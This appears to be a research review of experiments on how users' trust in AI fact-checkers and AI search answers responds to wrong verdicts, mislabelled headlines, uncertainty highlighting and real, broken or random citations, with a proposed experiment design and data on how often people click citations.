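| 1 | −0.5¢ (not significant) | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ |
| 3 | −0.8¢ | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ |
| 5 | −1.4¢ | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ |
| 7 | −1.2¢ | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ |
| 9 | −0.9¢ | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ |

Bets were half a cent lower after one confidently wrong answer, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). The experiments could still have missed a modest effect because each group was small, with about 18,000 rounds, or some 300 sessions, spread across all the conditions.

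These users had also already seen mistakes, since the AI would have been wrong about three times in the ten ordinary rounds before the confidently wrong answer. Those mistakes did little harm because the AI showed low confidence when it made them. People in the group with no confidently wrong answers correctly judged whether the AI was right in 92% of rounds, while the AI itself was right in 70%. So the experiment tests the effect of a first confidently wrong answer, not a first error. A user who has never caught their fact-checker in any mistake might react more strongly.

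After five confidently wrong answers in a row, users' bets fell by 1.4 cents and stayed down for the rest of the game. If a user had started with no opinion and tracked how often answers with a confidence above 55% were right, their estimate would have mostly recovered. It would have been about 86% after the first ten rounds, 50% after the five wrong answers and 83% by the end. Actual bets, however, averaged 5.4 cents up to round 40 and 5.3 cents afterwards. Users may have weighted failures more heavily than successes. They may also have suspected that the system could go wrong again at any moment, which is a reasonable worry after five failures in a row.

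The bets are an imperfect measure of trust, though, because users bet on their own decision about the AI, which could be that it was wrong. Somebody who had learned to disbelieve the AI's most confident answers could bet the full 10 cents against it. A low bet therefore means that the user finds it hard to tell when the AI is right, which would explain why nine bad answers lowered bets less than five did. In the group that saw nine, users' decisions recovered somewhat, from 72% correct up to round 40 to 84% after that.

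Underconfident answers also slowed the growth of users' earnings. After other participants saw five correct answers given with only 10% to 40% confidence, their earnings grew by 4.2 cents a round, compared with 5.2 cents for users who saw only ordinary rounds and 4.0 cents for those who saw five confidently wrong answers. A fact-checker that hedged everything to avoid being caught in an error would lose some of its usefulness this way.

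### One misclassified picture

*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to isolating a single error. In the experiment, 364 people saw 14 images with an AI's label for each. Some imagined that they were military operators looking for threats, and others that they were moderating social media for teenagers. They said whether they agreed with each label, then saw the correct one. The AI made either no mistakes or one, in which it flagged something harmless as dangerous. The mistake was either severe or mild, as rated by an earlier group, and came first, last or at a random point. Afterwards participants filled in a trust questionnaire, scored from 1 to 5.

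| When the mistake came | Trust after a severe mistake | Trust after a mild mistake |
|---|---|---|
| First image | 2.98 | 3.24 |
| Random position | 3.05 | 3.27 |
| Last image | 2.72 | 3.30 |
| No mistake | 3.40 | 3.26 |

A mild mistake made no visible difference to trust. Severe mistakes lowered it, most of all when they came last. The two groups in the bottom row saw no mistake, so the 0.14 difference between them is presumably chance and gives a rough idea of how noisy the other figures are. The drop from 3.40 to 2.72 is large by comparison, and took trust from slightly above the middle of the scale to slightly below it.

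One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

The effect came mainly from the military scenario, where trust was 0.85 points lower after a severe final mistake than with no mistake. In the social media scenario, the difference was 0.55 points and no comparison was statistically significant. With only about 23 people in each group and a strict correction for the number of comparisons, the experiment was too small to tell whether people care about severe errors in social media moderation.

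A fact-checker's mistake can be mild, such as calling a real quotation from a football manager fake, or severe, such as telling someone that two medicines are safe to take together when they are not. These results suggest that users would lose far more trust after the severe mistake, even if the fact-checker's overall record were the same. But a severe mistake isn't necessarily evidence that the system is less accurate in general.

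The experiment measured only attitudes, and it did so right after the last image. People who saw the severe mistake at the end had no chance to see the system label more images correctly. Those who saw one at the start then saw 13 correct labels, and in the social media scenario some of them said their opinion of the AI had improved.

### First impressions and last impressions

Other researchers have found that early errors reduce reliance the most. *When Algorithms Err* (2023) describes two experiments with a predictive algorithm that made one substantial error. Reliance fell sharply and lastingly when the error came soon after people started using the algorithm, but fell less and only temporarily when it came after long use. Nourani and colleagues (2021), cited by Dhuliawala and colleagues, reported that anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to what one sees first, affects reliance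 on AI systems.

The two studies measured different things, which may explain why this result looks like the opposite of Freel and colleagues'. A questionnaire straight after a final mistake records trust at its lowest point, whereas measuring reliance over many later decisions shows how long the drop lasts. It is also doubtful that Freel and colleagues found a real advantage for early mistakes. Trust was lower after severe mistakes on the last image than on the first (2.72 against 2.98), but they don't list that difference as significant.

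The counting benchmark predicts a sharper drop for newcomers but not a slower recovery. So if early errors have longer-lasting effects, some of that persistence is probably due to overreaction.

People who catch a fact-checker in an error on their first day are therefore the most likely to stop using it for good. They are also the people these experiments are least likely to track, because participants are paid only if they stay until the end.

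### From one error to five

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* measured how much people would pay to use an AI tool after watching it fail. Its 577 participants watched the tool draw ten diagrams from written instructions and get one, three or five of them wrong, depending on the group. Participants then saw new diagrams and bid for the chance to have the tool produce each one, with a reward of $0.50 if it succeeded. The bidding rules gave them an incentive to bid exactly what they thought the chance was worth.

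Average bids were $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five, so more errors reduced reliance, but only a little. If participants had expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, the chance they were bidding on would have been worth $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25 to them. That value fell by 20 cents between one error and five, while bids fell by 6 cents.

Participants had good reason to bid low. The demonstration used someone else's prompts, but they had to write their own for the new diagrams and may have doubted their ability to do it. If they expected to succeed only 60% as often as the demonstration suggested, the values would be $0.27, $0.21 and $0.15, which match the bid after one error but still fall twice as fast as the real bids. People seem to have combined what they saw with opinions they already held, adjusting about as much as someone whose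 earlier experience with such tools was equivalent to about 23 tasks.

The experimenters also expected errors on easy diagrams to do more harm than errors on hard ones, but the bids were $0.23 and $0.25, a difference that could be chance. This seems at odds with Müller-Trede and colleagues' finding on blatant mistakes. An error on a simple diagram may not be blatant in their sense, because participants could see every failure equally well whatever the difficulty. Errors on easy diagrams did slightly lower people's general expectations of AI.

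The experiment can't measure the effect of the first error because no group saw ten correct diagrams. The first error could have changed reliance more than each later error did. The experiment shows only that reliance does not collapse between the first error and the fifth.

### When nobody marks the answers

In all of these experiments the researchers told people which answers were wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens when people aren't told. Participants answered two-option reasoning questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that argued for one answer. In the first four conversations the chatbot was always right, always wrong or right half the time. The researchers measured how often it changed people's minds in the fifth.

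When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot that had always been right persuaded 67% of them, and one that had always been wrong persuaded 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Participants could not tell from the conversations alone which chatbot was accurate.

Reliance started high, rose little when the chatbot performed well, and fell gradually when people saw it make errors. In the first experiment, with 123 students, people's confidence shifted about 45 points towards the chatbot's answer after four conversations in which it had been right. After two right and two wrong, the shift was still about 30 points.

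These participants also relied on a chatbot more often than on a human adviser (83% of the time versus 65%), and a good record helped the chatbot more than it helped the human. In the 2015 experiments, by contrast, the people who had seen a model's record were the ones who avoided it. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, and a fluent chatbot arguing its case is much more persuasive than numbers alone. But people who use AI fact-checkers today are in a situation more like these students' than the business school forecasters', because they get an argument along with the verdict and seldom find out whether the verdict was right.

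### Whether people collapse after one error

On this evidence, trust does not typically collapse after a single error. One mild mistake left trust unchanged in Freel and colleagues' experiment, and one confidently wrong answer had no clear effect on bets in Dhuliawala and colleagues' experiment. One severe mistake lowered trust noticeably but did not eliminate it. The large shifts reported in 2015 followed a series of imperfect forecasts.

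Much of the apparent disagreement between studies comes from how researchers let people respond. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had to choose either the model or the human for all the paid forecasts. In the first study, confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no results and 2.63 among those who had seen both the model's and the human's. That difference was modest, but the first group was much more likely to bet on the model, because many people were close to the point where they would switch. When people can instead bid a few cents less or lower their confidence by a few points, a similar loss of trust shows up as a small adjustment. Choosing between a chatbot and a search engine is similar to the all-or-nothing choice, so a small loss of trust could change which one a person opens.

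Averages can also hide people who quit. One confidently wrong answer cut the average bet by about 8%. Everyone may have bet slightly less, or one user in thirteen may have stopped betting while the others carried on as before. The difference matters to someone who runs a fact-checking service, but the published averages don't show which happened.

These experiments make it harder to see people quit, because Dhuliawala and colleagues required users to play all 60 rounds and Freel and colleagues required participants to look at all 14 images. Outside the laboratory, a disappointed user can close the tab and never see the long run of correct answers that might have restored their trust.

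## Experiments with AI fact-checkers that are sometimes wrong

Researchers who test AI fact-checkers seldom tell participants which verdicts were wrong. They show participants claims and verdicts and measure what participants believe afterwards, so most of these experiments study undetected errors.

### Forty headlines and a 2023 chatbot

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines. Half of the headlines were true. Half favoured Democrats and half favoured Republicans. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. In both sets, a control group saw only the headlines, a second group also saw fact-checks written by people, a third also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, and a fourth could click a button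 to see ChatGPT's fact-check.

ChatGPT's verdicts were lopsided:

| | Called true | Called false | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 18 | 2 |

The main outcome was discernment, the ability to tell true claims from false ones. The researchers calculated it as the share of true headlines a person believed minus the share of false headlines they believed. Someone who believed 12 of the 20 true headlines and 5 of the 20 false ones would score 35 percentage points.

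ChatGPT caught 90% of the false headlines, but people who were shown its fact-checks were no better at telling true headlines from false ones. Their discernment was 4.5 points lower than the control group's, a difference that could be chance. People who could choose whether to see the fact-checks scored almost the same as the control group. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points and improved people's choices about what to share by 9 points.

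The table helps explain the failure. The human fact-checks raised belief in true headlines by 15.6 points but barely changed belief in false ones. People probably doubted many of the false headlines already. They needed confirmation of the true ones, and ChatGPT confirmed only three.

ChatGPT's mistakes also did harm. Belief in the four true headlines it called false fell by 12.8 points, and belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.1 points. Averaged over all 40 headlines, these six account for about 3.5 of the 4.5 points of lost discernment. The result for unsure verdicts rests on only two headlines, but a plausible reason for it is that ChatGPT often wrote that the event was possible but that it had no information about it, which a reader could take as mild support.

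The researchers told participants when a fact-check came from ChatGPT, but told the human fact-check group only that they would see fact-checking information. The 18-point gain with human fact-checks may therefore come partly from the missing AI label and partly from better answers.

When people could choose whether to open ChatGPT's fact-checks, about half opened nearly all of them, 37 of 40 on average, and the rest opened seven or eight. When ChatGPT correctly called a headline false, people who opened the fact-check were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than people who didn't. The fact-checks didn't necessarily cause this difference, because people chose which ones to open and may have been more curious about headlines they were already inclined to believe.

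### What newer models have changed

*Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalysed the data, counts "unsure" as wrong and reports that ChatGPT 3.5 gave the right verdict on 52% of the headlines. The GPT-5.1 fact-checker that He and colleagues built did far better and mostly lacked the older model's weakness on true headlines. Across their two studies, its left-leaning and right-leaning versions correctly labelled 80% to 91% of true headlines and 85% to 91% of false ones.

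He and colleagues had 705 Americans rate their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale. Participants then discussed each headline with the fact-checker and rated it again. The table shows the average change in trust.

| Headline | Verdict | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Right | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | Wrong | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
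| False | Right | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | Wrong | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

Most verdicts were right, so the fact-checker generally moved people towards the truth. The finding that AI fact-checks do not help people therefore no longer holds for good current systems. But wrong verdicts still mislead people, even with the newer model. When the fact-checker called a true headline false, trust fell about as much as it rose after a correct verdict.

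People resisted wrong verdicts on false headlines somewhat more. Those verdicts raised trust in the headlines by only a third to three-fifths as much as right verdicts lowered it, perhaps because some of the headlines sounded implausible whatever the chatbot said. The comparison is rough because the researchers did not plant the errors, and the fact-checker presumably got the confusing headlines wrong.

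He and colleagues suggest three reasons why their results were better than DeVerna and colleagues'. Their chatbot could search the web and had instructions for fact-checking, their headlines were all recent, and their participants had a live conversation instead of looking at screenshots. The designs also differ in another way. DeVerna and colleagues compared separate groups, whereas He and colleagues asked each person to rate the same headline before and after a conversation. Some participants may have changed their rating because they felt that was expected, which probably inflates the newer figures.

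The Study 1 effects in the table imply that, leaving aside "unverifiable" verdicts, a fact-checker raises trust in true headlines on average only if it gets more than 51% of them right. GPT-5.1 is well above that threshold. ChatGPT 3.5 gave a definite verdict on seven true headlines and got three right, or 43%.

### Politics made little difference

The left-leaning version searched outlets such as MSNBC and *The Guardian*, and the right-leaning one searched outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. Each was also instructed to express the matching political outlook. In the first study, everyone used both versions, one after the other. In the second, participants chose one, and 89% of liberals and 64% of conservatives chose the version that matched their politics.

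People mostly recognised which way a chatbot leaned, but the leaning hardly affected their response. The one clear exception was that participants' trust in true headlines that were awkward for their own side rose less when they saw the chatbot as politically distant. There was no such pattern for false headlines.

This seems to conflict with the experiment in which messages hinting that ChatGPT favoured the opposing party made it less persuasive. Those messages gave people a reason to suspect the chatbot, while He and colleagues only listed example outlets in a tutorial. Their participants also had no proof that any verdict was wrong. People who catch a politically distant fact-checker in an error might well decide that it was biased all along, but neither experiment tested that.

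### Wrong labels on accurate news

People followed wrong labels on news stories well before chatbots wrote the labels. In *Fake Claims of Fake News*, Freeze, Baumgartner and colleagues (2021) found that a valid warning after a misleading story slightly helped people discard the false information. A false warning on an accurate story made it less credible and led people to discard true information, which psychologists call the tainted truth effect. The four mislabelled headlines in DeVerna and colleagues' study are an AI example of this effect.

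Leaving a story unlabelled can also affect whether people believe it. He and colleagues cite Pennycook and colleagues (2020), who found that when some false headlines carry warnings, people judge the false headlines without warnings to be more accurate than they otherwise would. Someone used to a fact-checker flagging falsehoods might likewise take a missing warning, or a vague answer, as approval.

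*People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong* (Horne and Nevo, 2025) reports three experiments with 1,313 people, who showed the same reliance on mistaken labels. Horne and Nevo argue that people have a sensible habit of trusting warning labels, because most labels they see are correct and come from human fact-checkers. People then keep trusting the labels when one is wrong. The habit is reasonable by the benchmark for rational reliance. If Horne and Nevo are right, it should weaken as people see more wrong labels, but only if they find out that the labels were wrong.

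The habit might not carry over to AI fact-checkers if people trusted them less to begin with. In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 291 Americans simulated social media posts marked as false by either an AI system or human fact-checkers. Some participants saw evidence contradicting the post, some saw a note about suspicious wording, and some got no explanation. Participants trusted the two kinds of fact-checker about equally, according to Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons*.

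The equal averages hid two opposing beliefs about machines. People thought AI was more objective and precise than humans, which raised their trust, but also that it lacked human judgement, which lowered it. They mentioned the lack of judgement more often when the AI presented evidence than when it pointed to suspicious wording. Liao and colleagues didn't study mistakes, but their results suggest how people might interpret one. A misread source would confirm the suspicion that machines can't weigh evidence. A wrong fact or figure would be more surprising, and perhaps more damaging, because people expect AI to be precise.

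### Why access to evidence is not detection

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested how well people can use a search engine to check an AI fact-checker's verdicts. They gave 199 people six factual questions with four possible answers each. A chatbot running on GPT-4.1 had already answered every question, three correctly and three incorrectly. One button opened a Google search for the question, and participants could also use any other website or chatbot. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

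Participants continued to rely too much on the chatbot. Their odds of answering correctly were almost eight times as high when it was right as when it was wrong, and its wrong answers misled many of them. They did use some judgment, since their odds of agreeing with it were about three times as high when it was right.

The browsing records help explain why. Whether people checked answers was mostly a matter of personal habit. Eighty-two people opened at least one ordinary website on every one of the six questions, 63 never opened any, and only 54 opened them on some questions but not others. People who trusted chatbots more opened fewer. Whether the chatbot's answer was right had no measurable effect on whether people checked it, so wrong answers didn't look any more suspicious than right ones.

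When participants thought a question was hard for a chatbot, they checked more, but they also became more likely to reject the chatbot's answer whether it was right or wrong.

Opening more ordinary websites did not make people more accurate either. This is partly because the researchers chose questions on which web pages conflict, and had the chatbot give the most common misleading answer from the search results. For example, people were asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, but the chatbot said it was the *Anopheles* mosquito. People who searched could easily find pages that seemed to support the mistake. A claim that the first search result settles, such as one about bus fares, would be much easier to check.

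Other experiments suggest the problem extends beyond trick questions. Yazan and colleagues cite five by Aslett and colleagues (2024), in which searching online to evaluate false or misleading news articles made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate them as true. They also cite Si and colleagues (2024), who found that people checking claims with ChatGPT were faster than people reading Wikipedia passages and about as accurate, but did worse when ChatGPT's explanation was wrong.

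People were more accurate overall when they consulted another AI tool, but the benefit was clear only when the first chatbot had been right. The second AI opinion seems to have reassured people about correct answers more than it helped them catch wrong ones.

Participants who wanted to check the chatbot's answers generally looked elsewhere instead of opening its links. Yazan and colleagues made sure that all the links worked, but the links made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants opened. The chatbot's tone mattered more than its links. About half the participants had a chatbot that used emojis and friendly phrases, and their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high as the other participants' odds.

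To detect an error, a person has to decide to check the answer, find a page that contradicts it, notice the contradiction, and believe the page over the chatbot, and some people fail at each step.

An undetected error leaves later reliance largely unchanged. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, whether the chatbot was right on the first question each person saw made no significant difference to how often people agreed with it over the whole session. Early errors had lasting effects in some of the earlier experiments on algorithms, but in those experiments people saw that the algorithm had been wrong.

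People may keep relying on a chatbot even when they vaguely sense that it makes mistakes. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants got no feedback on their answers. Afterwards they rated how often their chatbot had said something incorrect, from 1 to 7. The rating was 3.0 for a chatbot that had been right in all four earlier conversations and 4.0 for one that had been wrong in all four. Yet in the fifth conversation, about a question participants felt unsure of, the two chatbots changed people's minds about equally often, 90% and 89% of the time.

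### Which verdicts look like errors

People who get no feedback have to judge a verdict against what they already believe. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026) tested how prior beliefs affect people's response to a correct verdict on a politically sensitive claim. Participants read an invented report that a fall in gun ownership had caused Kentucky's lowest rate of violent crime in 50 years. An AI fact-checker then explained that gun ownership had not changed and so could not be the cause, which was unwelcome news for supporters of gun control.

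The first study had 302 participants. Before seeing the correction, they expected the fact-checker to be about 70% accurate on average, but individual guesses ranged from 0% to 100%. After seeing it, participants who were more liberal and pro-gun-control still believed the claim more than others did, but they did not rate the fact-checker as less reliable.

In the second study, 1,072 people saw the same claim and correction and then read that the fact-checker was either 67% or 97% accurate. Prior views predicted continued belief in both cases, but about a third less strongly when the stated accuracy was 97%. This time, supporters of gun control also rated the fact-checker as less reliable. A three-point difference on the seven-point scale of political views corresponded to a rating about half a point lower for the 67% system and a quarter of a point lower for the 97% system. Stating 97% accuracy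 instead of 67% raised the average rating by only about half a point, from 4.53 to 4.99 out of 7.

Amaddio and colleagues point out that motivated reasoning may not explain all of these results, because people may simply be relying on what they know best. For example, suppose someone is 90% sure that a claim is true, and a fact-checker that is right 67% of the time calls it false. The chance that the claim is true and the fact-checker wrong is 0.9 × 0.33, or 0.297. The chance that the claim is false and the fact-checker right is 0.1 × 0.67, or 0.067. The person should therefore be 0.297 / (0.297 + 0.067), or 82%, sure that the fact-checker has made a mistake. If the fact-checker is right 97% of the time, the figure falls to 22%.

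Someone who thought the claim only 20% likely to be true would see an 11% chance that the same verdict from the 67%-accurate system was wrong. Both people are reasoning correctly, but the fact-checker appears to have made an error to one and to have been right to the other.

The same arithmetic explains why people miss real errors. If the fact-checker wrongly calls a false claim true, the person who was already 90% sure the claim was true would see only a 5% chance of a mistake, even with the 67% system. Similarly, Yazan and colleagues found that people who said they were familiar with a topic agreed more with the chatbot's wrong answers about it.

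Two people with opposite views could use the same fact-checker for a year and end up with opposite opinions of its accuracy. Each would remember the times it contradicted something they knew to be true, but would have little reason to notice when it wrongly agreed with them.

Amaddio and colleagues' evidence is narrower than this argument because they tested only one false claim, which favored one side of one debate, and the fact-checker was always right. They also collected the data in 2023, when few people had used an AI fact-checker. People with more experience of one might give its verdicts more weight relative to their own beliefs.

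In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), a small study of an AI checking tool, 22 people checked data-driven articles with an automatic checker and manual tools. The automatic checker got 44 of 45 verdicts right, and the participants got 42 right. For 12 participants, trust grew when different sources of evidence agreed and fell when they conflicted. Because the checker gave only one wrong verdict, many of those conflicts probably did not come from its mistakes.

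### The experiment that nobody seems to have run

No experiment published by December 2026 seems to have given people a fact-check, revealed that it was wrong, and measured how they treated the next one. Jones and colleagues came closest, but their participants answered reasoning questions with a chatbot that was wrong either half the time or always. The bidding experiment with AI-drawn diagrams had no error-free group.

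The missing experiment also has to measure scepticism, verification and reliance in the same people. After catching an error, a user might become more sceptical without checking more, or check more and still follow most verdicts. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of related work, groups studies by which of these three stages they mainly focus on.

A workable design could give each participant 20 claims and ask for their own answer before showing each verdict. The first ten verdicts would be right. On the eleventh claim, participants would fall into three groups at random:

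| Group | Verdict on claim 11 | Told the truth about claim 11? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Right | Yes |
| B | Wrong | Yes |
| C | Wrong | No |

Groups B and C see the same mistake, so any later difference between them comes from learning that it was a mistake. Groups A and B both get one piece of feedback, so a difference between them comes from the mistake rather than from the checking itself.

The remaining nine verdicts would have to include both right and wrong ones so that the researchers could calculate overreliance and underreliance separately. Otherwise, any drop in reliance would look like a harmful overreaction if all nine were right, or wise if all were wrong. The researchers should also ask participants how much they have used such systems and, both before and after the error, how accurate they expect this one to be. They could then compare each person's reaction with what would be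 reasonable for someone with that much experience.

Researchers have to plant the error, because good fact-checkers no longer make enough mistakes for an experiment. Yazan and colleagues wanted to use questions that earlier chatbots had failed to answer correctly, but found that current models could answer most of them. Planting the error also lets researchers randomize whether the wrong verdict pleases or annoys the participant, which matters if prior beliefs affect what people count as an error.

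Some of the people Ryser and colleagues surveyed had never heard of hallucinations and lost trust just from seeing an example in the questionnaire. Unless all participants know beforehand that AI systems make mistakes, the experiment would partly measure the effect of learning this for the first time.

Telling people about an error is also different from letting them find it. To study errors people find themselves, researchers could make the error easier to spot for a random half of participants, for example by putting the contradicting passage next to the verdict instead of behind a link. They would then compare everyone in one half with everyone in the other, rather than people who noticed the error with people who missed it.

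Such an experiment would need many participants. Suppose people normally follow 75% of verdicts, and a revealed error cuts that to 65% on the next claim. Researchers would need about 325 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance threshold. They would need about 875 per group to detect a drop to 69%, which is proportionally about as large as the drop in the betting game. Measuring reliance on several later claims per person would reduce these numbers.

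Participants should also be free to leave, so that researchers can count those who quit. Researchers could let participants use a search engine for the last nine claims and invite them to come back a week later with claims of their own.

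## Experiments on citations, real and hallucinated

An invented source can be a stronger sign that an AI fact-checker is unreliable than a wrong verdict, because it may mean that the system writes its evidence from memory. But most people don't open citations, and until they do, a citation to a page that doesn't exist looks exactly like a real one.

### Reassurance and evidence

A citation reassures people just by being there. If a fact-checker says that bus fares rose by a fifth and links to the transport authority, the answer looks researched, whatever the linked page says. The link also lets readers check the figure, but only if they open and read the page. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of 489,283 chatbot answers and users' replies to them, similarly distinguishes answers that invoke an authority from those that supply material the user can inspect.

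A bad citation can reassure people as much as a good one until someone checks it. Two experiments from early 2024 tested how much people's trust depended on whether citations were good or bad.

### One bad link in an answer

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) recruited 4,927 people who roughly matched the US adult population. Each participant read answers to nine search queries, such as whether more gun control increases or reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. The queries were questions rather than claims to check, so the answers contained no verdicts. The researchers took the answers from Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of its results pages, and did not change the wording.

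One group saw the text labelled as an AI answer, and another saw the same text presented as an ordinary search result. Four more groups saw the AI version with one addition: links to sources, coloured highlighting of how certain the system was, a line giving the share of users who had found such answers helpful, or an explanation of how AI search works. Each group had about 800 people.

Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that each answer was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. The researchers reversed the rating for bias and averaged the five ratings to get a trust score. They also asked whether participants would share the answer with an interested friend.

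| Comparison | Change in trust | Change in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search label instead of AI label | +0.04 (borderline) | +0.14 |
| Links to sources instead of none | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| One bad link instead of all good links | −0.02 (could be chance) | −0.01 (could be chance) |
| Certainty highlighting instead of none | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Low-certainty highlighting only, instead of both kinds | −0.34 | −0.49 |
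| Explanation of AI search instead of none | −0.01 (could be chance) | +0.01 (could be chance) |
| Few users found it helpful, instead of many | −0.21 | −0.29 |

Links raised the average trust score only slightly, by about 0.09 points. Showing readers an invented percentage of satisfied users changed it by more than twice as much.

For seven of the nine answers, the researchers also made a version with one bad link, which was broken in five cases and led to an irrelevant page in two. Each participant who saw links got three of these versions. The figures imply that links raised trust by roughly 0.10 points when they were all good and 0.08 when one was bad. Within the margin of error, a bad link could have reduced the 0.10-point gain by up to about 0.05 points, or half.

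Li and Aral conclude that references raise trust even when they are hallucinated. Their experiment supports a slightly narrower claim, because they replaced only one link per answer and left any others unchanged. An answer whose sources were all invented might gain less trust.

Asked how governments fight inflation, Google's system had recommended raising public spending and cutting taxes, which are remedies for *deflation*, and had cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". The researchers left this answer unchanged, and it was one of only three answers out of nine in which links significantly raised trust.

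Participants probably opened few of the bad links. Those whose answers included links made about one extra click for every three answers and spent six seconds longer on each answer. Li and Aral also looked at participants whose first answer contained a bad link, since people took the most care over the first answer. These participants trusted that answer, and the nine answers overall, no less than others did.

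Links raised trust more among people without a college degree than among people with one, although people with degrees trusted AI answers more overall. Links also had a larger effect on people who worked outside the technology industry than on those in it, and on Democrats than on Republicans. How often someone used AI made no significant difference. The explanation of AI search had no effect on average but made people without degrees more willing to share the answers.

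### Showing doubt costs more than citing badly

Li and Aral's experiment used green and orange highlighting. Green meant that Google had found content similar to the statement, and orange meant that it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Some answers had both colours and others only orange.

Li and Aral report that highlighting lowers trust whether the system's certainty is high or low. But nobody saw an answer with only green highlighting, so the experiment can't show the effect of high certainty alone. Nearly all of the loss of trust seems to come from answers with only orange highlighting. If orange-only answers made up between a third and a half of the highlighted answers, answers with both colours scored between 0.04 points below and 0.01 points above answers without highlighting.

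It was reasonable for people to trust the orange statements less, because the researchers had chosen statements that conflicted with other evidence online. Marking doubtful statements lowered trust, by about 0.3 points when the answer had only orange highlighting, while adding links raised it slightly even when one of them was bad. A developer who judged designs by users' trust ratings would therefore remove the highlighting and keep the links, including the bad one.

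### Citations picked at random

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 participants each type ten questions of their choice into a website and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which were up to three sentences long. Answers came with no citations, one or five, depending on the participant's group. Each citation was a small number that showed a web address when the participant moved the mouse over it.

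Some participants saw addresses of search results relevant to the answer. Others saw addresses that the website drew at random from other people's questions, so an answer about the distance to the moon might cite a page about house prices. These citations were unsupported rather than hallucinated, since the pages existed.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, though the difference between one and five could be due to chance. In an analysis that adjusted for demographics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones.

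This leaves random citations only about 0.13 points ahead of no citations. Ding and colleagues say that citations raised trust even when they were random, but with about 870 ratings of answers with random citations, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The gap between relevant and random citations is doubtful too. Participants looked at the address behind a citation for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any. For the other 90%, random and relevant citations looked identical on the screen, so participants could not have reacted to the difference. Most of the gap is probably a chance difference between the two groups. The finding that citations raised trust, even though participants rarely checked where they led, is better supported.

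### Does checking lower trust, or do doubters check more?

Participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. The researchers see checking as a sign of distrust, drawing on the philosopher Annette Baier, whose work suggests that trusting someone means not monitoring them. But participants could check the citations before rating the answers, so checking could equally have lowered their trust.

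*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* offers a way to distinguish the two explanations. In its main experiment, 308 people saw eight difficult questions with an AI system's answers, half of which were wrong. Four of the answers each came with three real and mostly accurate sources. Participants rated the quality of each answer's justification from 1 to 7.

| | Opened a source | Did not open one | Difference |
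|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer right | 5.04 | 5.29 | −0.25 |
| AI's answer wrong | 4.08 | 4.87 | −0.79 |

People opened sources about equally often for right and wrong answers, so they apparently couldn't tell beforehand which answers to doubt. If ratings were lower only because doubters clicked more, the difference should be similar for right and wrong answers. The extra half-point difference for wrong answers presumably comes from what people read when they clicked. The researchers leave both explanations open, and both may be partly true.

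In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 participants used an AI research assistant with and without a display that set out the evidence claim by claim. They trusted the AI less with the display, by 0.44 standard deviations. Because they all used both versions, their earlier doubts can't explain the difference. Their reliance on the AI did not change significantly, though the study was small.

People don't always open a source because they doubt the answer. In Li and Aral's experiment, people with more trust in the AI answers clicked more and spent less time on the page. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) found that users clicked more links in reports that an AI judge rated as high quality (5.5%) than in those it rated as low quality (3.8%). Some of these users probably clicked because they wanted to read the paper.

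### How often people open citations

The best evidence comes from records of ordinary browsing. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) used monitoring software to track 900 consenting US adults in March 2025. When a results page had an AI Overview, they almost never clicked on the sources it cited. They also clicked on ordinary results less often than on pages without one (8% of visits against 15%) and were more likely to stop browsing altogether (26% against 16%). The study counted clicks on only the first three cited sources, so it may have missed a few.

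Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, used records from US desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025. In these records, 74.4% of the households that used ChatGPT never followed a link from it to another website, compared with 9.6% for Google. The comparison is unfair to ChatGPT because many of its sessions involve no web search and so have no links to open. On the other hand, some of the visits they counted were to online tools and had nothing to do with checking.

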